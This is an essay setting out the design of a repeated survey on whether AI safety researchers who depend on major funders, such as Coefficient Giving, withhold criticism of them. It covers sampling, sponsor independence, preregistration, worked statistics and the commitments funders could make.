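About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. Growth of 20% a year would bring the total to about 1,300 by late 2026. The 2025 count misses many university researchers who work on safety in departments that aren't labelled as AI safety. It also looks low for some groups. For example, it lists ten people at Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, but a member of the centre estimated 18. However, the count also includes some staff who mostly do other work. A list of 1,600 current researchers seems a reasonable target.

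The team could start with the staff pages of the 115 or so organisations in that count, then add authors and grant recipients. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports 226 grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, 234 by Manifund and 89 by the SFF.

A list of all AI researchers would be too broad. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 of them for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), and only 3% gave existential risk as their main worry. Most of the 4,000 probably have no reason to fear a safety funder, although people can work on safety without making existential risk their main worry. A conference guest list would be too narrow. When 59 leaders of the field answered a survey before a summit in February 2026, critics objected that most of the guests held similar views. The team could test its own list by checking whether it includes the funder's best-known critics.

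AI safety training fellowships expect to graduate 2,000–2,500 people in 2026, more than the field's full-time workforce. Fellows may depend heavily on funders for a first job, but few have published much. It would be best to invite a random sample of fellows and report their answers separately.

Old staff pages can help the team find people who have left. Goldman, Carter and colleagues (2020) surveyed US federal scientists in 2018 for *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had removed its staff directory from its website, so they used a copy that an archiving project had saved.

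Refused applicants are harder to find. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Grantee and Applicant Perception Report* can cover them where a funder takes open applications. But Manzione, a director at the Center, points out that funders who seek out their own grantees have no declined applicants to survey. Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research, and researchers it never approached may not know that it considered them. Everything on Manifund is public, so the team could also invite people whose proposals there attracted no money. It could ask other funders to forward an invitation to everyone they turned down and to report how many they sent.

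The survey list should include applicants rejected at the first stage. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Applicant perception report*, based on a 2013 survey of applicants this British funder had rejected, found that those who had reached the second stage rated it higher on almost every measure than those who had not. Surveying only rejected applicants who got past the first stage would therefore make a funder look better than it is.

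### Who runs the study and who pays

The funders and companies that this study would investigate are also the most likely to pay for it. Refusing their money would help, but the team also needs control of the data. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Michael Wagner, who had spent more than 500 hours observing Meta's joint research with academics. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say on methods and interpretation. But Meta covered the study's costs, kept the raw data and could refuse requests on legal or privacy grounds.

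One team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. He considered the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think others should copy it.

In AI safety, the equivalent data would be a funder's records of applications and grants. The team should ask for them at the start and publish a list of whatever the funder refuses to provide. Social Science One's *Facebook Project FAQ* describes similar terms for an earlier project that gave academics access to Facebook data. Facebook could reject a publication only if it broke the law or endangered users' privacy. The academics had to say publicly if the company withheld relevant data. Nonprofit foundations paid for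 the research. That arrangement would need changes here, because some of the foundations are themselves under study.

A public research council, or a foundation that makes no AI safety grants, would be the best sponsor. If neither is willing, several funders and companies could each pay an equal share into a university account before the work begins, with no right to take the money back. They would all still prefer a flattering result, but none could cut off the study's funding if they disliked the findings.

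The university should have no grants from these funders and a firm policy on publication. After a dispute involving one of its own researchers, the University of Toronto banned contract clauses that let sponsors suppress or censor results. Kneller and colleagues report that most American and Canadian research universities now let sponsors delay a paper only for a limited time, usually under six months. A six-month delay would still be too long for a survey the team plans to repeat every year.

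The organisations named on the invitation also matter. Iowa State University and the Union of Concerned Scientists ran the survey of federal scientists together, and Goldman and colleagues thought that people's opinions of the Union may have affected who replied. An AI safety survey that a campaign group helped to organise would run the same risk.

### Registering the plan

Before inviting participants, the team should publish its questions, its planned calculations and its definition of dependence. Otherwise, it could decide after seeing the answers whether someone who gets 40% of their salary from Coefficient counts as dependent, and choose whichever definition gives the more striking result.

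Ideally, the study would be a registered report, which a journal reviews and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis got a positive result in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format for ideas they doubt, which would explain part of the difference, but ordinary journals probably also miss many negative results. A finding that funders do not cause self-censorship would be a negative result. Since a journal's review could take months, the team may have to put the plan for its first survey in a public registry and seek a journal's agreement for later surveys.

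The plan should also state in advance what each pattern of results would mean. In this table, the gap is the rate of withheld criticism among dependent researchers minus the rate among other researchers. The second column compares dependent researchers' anonymous comments with signed ones. The third compares their published criticism of their own funder with the amount expected from their criticism of others.

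| Survey | Anonymous comments | Publications | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap above zero | More serious criticism | Less criticism than expected | Dependence probably causes self-censorship |
| Gap above zero | More serious criticism | As much as expected | Some people keep quiet, but the field still hears plenty of criticism |
| No sizeable gap | More serious criticism | Less than expected | People probably hid their fear from the survey |
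| No sizeable gap | No more than in signed comments | Less than expected | Agreement or selection is more likely than fear |
| No sizeable gap, both rates above 25% | More serious criticism | As much as expected | People fear speaking out, but not because of dependence |
| No sizeable gap, both rates 25% or lower | No more than in signed comments | As much as expected | The funder is cleared of causing silence |
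| Any other pattern | | | Unresolved |

"Above zero" means the whole 95% interval is above zero. "No sizeable gap" means the whole interval is below 10 points. An interval that includes zero should not be enough to clear a funder, because a very small survey would then clear almost every funder. The 10-point limit is a judgement, and the other two columns need their own limits. If the survey covered 250 dependent researchers and 150 others, and the true rate was 18% in both groups, the funder would have about a 70% chance of passing the survey part of the test.

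Before concluding that a funder does not cause self-censorship, the team should also confirm that people who left or were refused grants report no more fear than current researchers. Even then, the funder might have chosen grantees who already agreed with it.

### Running the survey

The team should interview some researchers before it writes the final questions. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied 162 scientists whose government health grants, mostly for research on sexual behaviour and drug use, had come under political attack in 2003. Kempner interviewed 30 of them, used their answers to design a questionnaire and sent it to all 162. Of the 82 who replied, about half had removed controversial words from later grant applications, and 24% had reframed or dropped studies. Four had changed jobs, left the country or given up academic research because of the controversy, although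 none of the 162 had lost a grant.

Kempner asked separately about changes in wording and changes in research. Goldman and colleagues combined the two by asking whether people had avoided "working on climate change or using the phrase". At the EPA, 31% agreed, but that figure may include both people who changed only a few words and people who abandoned a project. An AI safety survey should ask separately about softening a criticism and leaving it out.

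Iowa State gave each person on its list an access code so that nobody could answer twice, then deleted the codes, email addresses and other identifying details from completed surveys. It also let people answer on paper or by telephone, but only 33 of 4,211 used either option. The overall response rate was just under 7%, and officials at some agencies had told staff not to take part. A team that contacts a much smaller field and explains the study well might reach 50%, about what Kempner achieved.

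If half of 1,600 researchers responded, the survey would have 800 respondents. If half of those held a serious criticism of the dominant funder, the team could ask 400 people whether they had withheld it. The team should ask them directly, because a crosswise question would widen the margin of error on the gap from about 8 points to 19.

### An example with 400 respondents

Suppose 250 of the 400 depend on the dominant funder and 75 of them (30%) say they have withheld their criticism for fear of a penalty. Of the 150 who do not depend on it, 27 (18%) say the same. The gap is 12 points, and its standard error is

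√(0.30 × 0.70/250 + 0.18 × 0.82/150) = 0.043, or 4.3 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 20 points. If the two groups were otherwise alike, dependence would explain why about 30 of the 75 people stayed silent. The table shows how much the result depends on honest answers and on who is still in the field.

| Assumption | Dependent | Others | Gap | 95% interval |
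|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answered honestly and no critics had left | 30% | 18% | 12 points | 4–20 |
| Dependent researchers under-reported by 10 points | 40% | 18% | 22 points | 14–30 |
| Both groups under-reported by 10 points | 40% | 28% | 12 points | 4–20 |
| 40 dependent researchers who kept quiet from fear had left | 40% | 18% | 22 points | 13–30 |
| 40 dependent researchers who criticised openly had left | 26% | 18% | 8 points | 0–16 |

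The last two rows include the 40 people who left, as if they had stayed and answered. Without them, the measured gap is too small if mostly frightened critics left, and too large if mostly open critics did. The separate list of people who left should help the team tell which happened more often. The intervals are calculated as if each assumption were exactly right, so the real uncertainty is larger.

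The same respondents should also answer questions about a comparison organisation that funds nobody in the field, so that the team can subtract any gap unrelated to the funder.

### Coding publications and releasing the results

Kempner noted that keyword searches could no longer show whether funding for the subject had fallen, because scientists had removed controversial words from their applications. A frightened AI safety researcher might similarly write "a major funder" instead of "Coefficient Giving". Coders should therefore read whole texts and record criticism of unnamed but recognisable targets separately from criticism of named ones. They should not know the survey results while they work.

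The team should release the results of the survey, comments and publications together, on a date set in advance. Meta and the academics planned 17 papers. The first four were among those in which Meta's researchers expected the smallest effects, and those researchers had recommended starting with them. There was an innocent explanation, since the four were experiments and so quicker to analyse, but many early headlines suggested that Facebook was not the problem. Meta also wanted to issue its own statement before the papers came out, and held back only after the lead academics objected. A contract could require sponsors to wait for the results like everyone else.

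### Repeating the survey

The first survey would come before most of the donations, though not before nonprofits began to expect them. The team should then repeat it each year. Anthropic's co-founders may have to hold most of their shares until November 2027, so a survey in early 2028 could catch the effects of gifts that a mid-2027 one would miss. Canelakes notes that donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors set money aside for charity, have no annual payout requirement, so some nonprofits may receive money years after the donor put it in the fund.

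The core questions need to stay the same from one survey to the next. The Union of Concerned Scientists had surveyed federal scientists nine times since 2005, but Goldman and colleagues could compare only three of their ten main questions with earlier years, partly because the wording had changed.

Changes in who replies can also make survey trends misleading. The share of EPA respondents who said they could not voice concerns without fear of retaliation rose from 24% in 2015 to 44% in 2018. But the number who said this fell from 382 to 191, which implies that the total answering the question fell from about 1,600 to 430. Fear may have grown, or the less worried scientists may have stopped replying.

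Surveying the same people each year would measure change more precisely. With 250 dependent researchers in each survey, the margin of error for a change in their rate of self-censorship would be about 8 percentage points if the respondents were different each year, and about 6 if they were the same people and their answers had a correlation of 0.5. Iowa State's method of deleting all identifying details would make it impossible to link a person's answers across years, but respondents could instead create a private code that they can reproduce each time.

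### How the study could go wrong

| Problem | How it would show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Leading questions | Random halves of the sample get different wordings, and their rates differ by more than chance allows | Report both rates and keep the more neutral wording |
| Critics more eager to answer | People who reply at once report more withheld criticism than those who need several reminders | Report a range that assumes less withholding among people who never replied |
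| Frightened people staying away | Dependent researchers reply less often or skip questions about the funder | Report a range that assumes more withholding among them |
| Leaks of identity | An outside tester can match comments to authors, or somebody at the funder mentions a private answer | Stop releasing comments and warn the respondents |
| A sponsor's veto | Records arrive late, questions disappear or the release date passes | Publish every request from a sponsor and what the team did about it |

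A survey could attract eager critics and lose frightened people, which would bias the result in opposite directions, and the team couldn't assume that the two biases cancelled out. Three of the scientists Kempner contacted declined because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic about taking part. Fear of subpoenas is reasonable in AI safety too, after OpenAI demanded its critics' private messages. The team should delete names and email addresses as soon as it has finished with them, so that it can't be forced to hand them over.

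If 200 people see each version and the rate is about 25%, a test of the wording can distinguish only differences of more than 8 or 9 points from chance. It could miss smaller effects, so the trial interviews still matter.

### What funders and companies can do

A funder can promise in writing that it will not refuse, cut or delay a grant because somebody criticised the funder or its donors, and that it will not warn other funders about the critic. In Coefficient's case, Good Ventures should sign too, since it can decline a grant that Coefficient recommends. Grantmakers may still mark applicants down for poor reasoning, and they could use that as a pretext for punishing critics, so they should have to record the flaw they found whenever they reject or cut a grant to a public critic.

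Renewal rates alone can't show whether a funder keeps its promise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the renewal rate from 90% to 80%, an analyst would need about 200 critics and 200 similar grantees who had kept quiet, but Coefficient made only 226 AI grants in 2025. Letting an outside auditor read the files and emails on every rejected critic and on a matched group of other applicants would be more practical. The auditor would miss anything that grantmakers only said aloud, so the funder should also let the team test its grantmakers with proposals that differ only in whether the applicant has criticised the funder.

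Publishing feedback from grantees and applicants would also help. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Grantee and Applicant Perception Report (2025)* (2026) summarizes findings from both groups, and the foundation published a response. A funder could also make longer grants, or guarantee a year of funding after any decision not to renew, so that a critic would have time to find another funder.

AI companies could release current and former staff from non-disparagement agreements for anything they tell the survey team. Google DeepMind could do this without first settling the wider dispute over its lifetime clause. A promise about donations is harder to arrange, because about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its giving programme and each chooses where to give. But Anthropic controls the matching gifts, so it could promise not to withhold them from nonprofits that criticise it, and let an auditor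 check every match it refuses.
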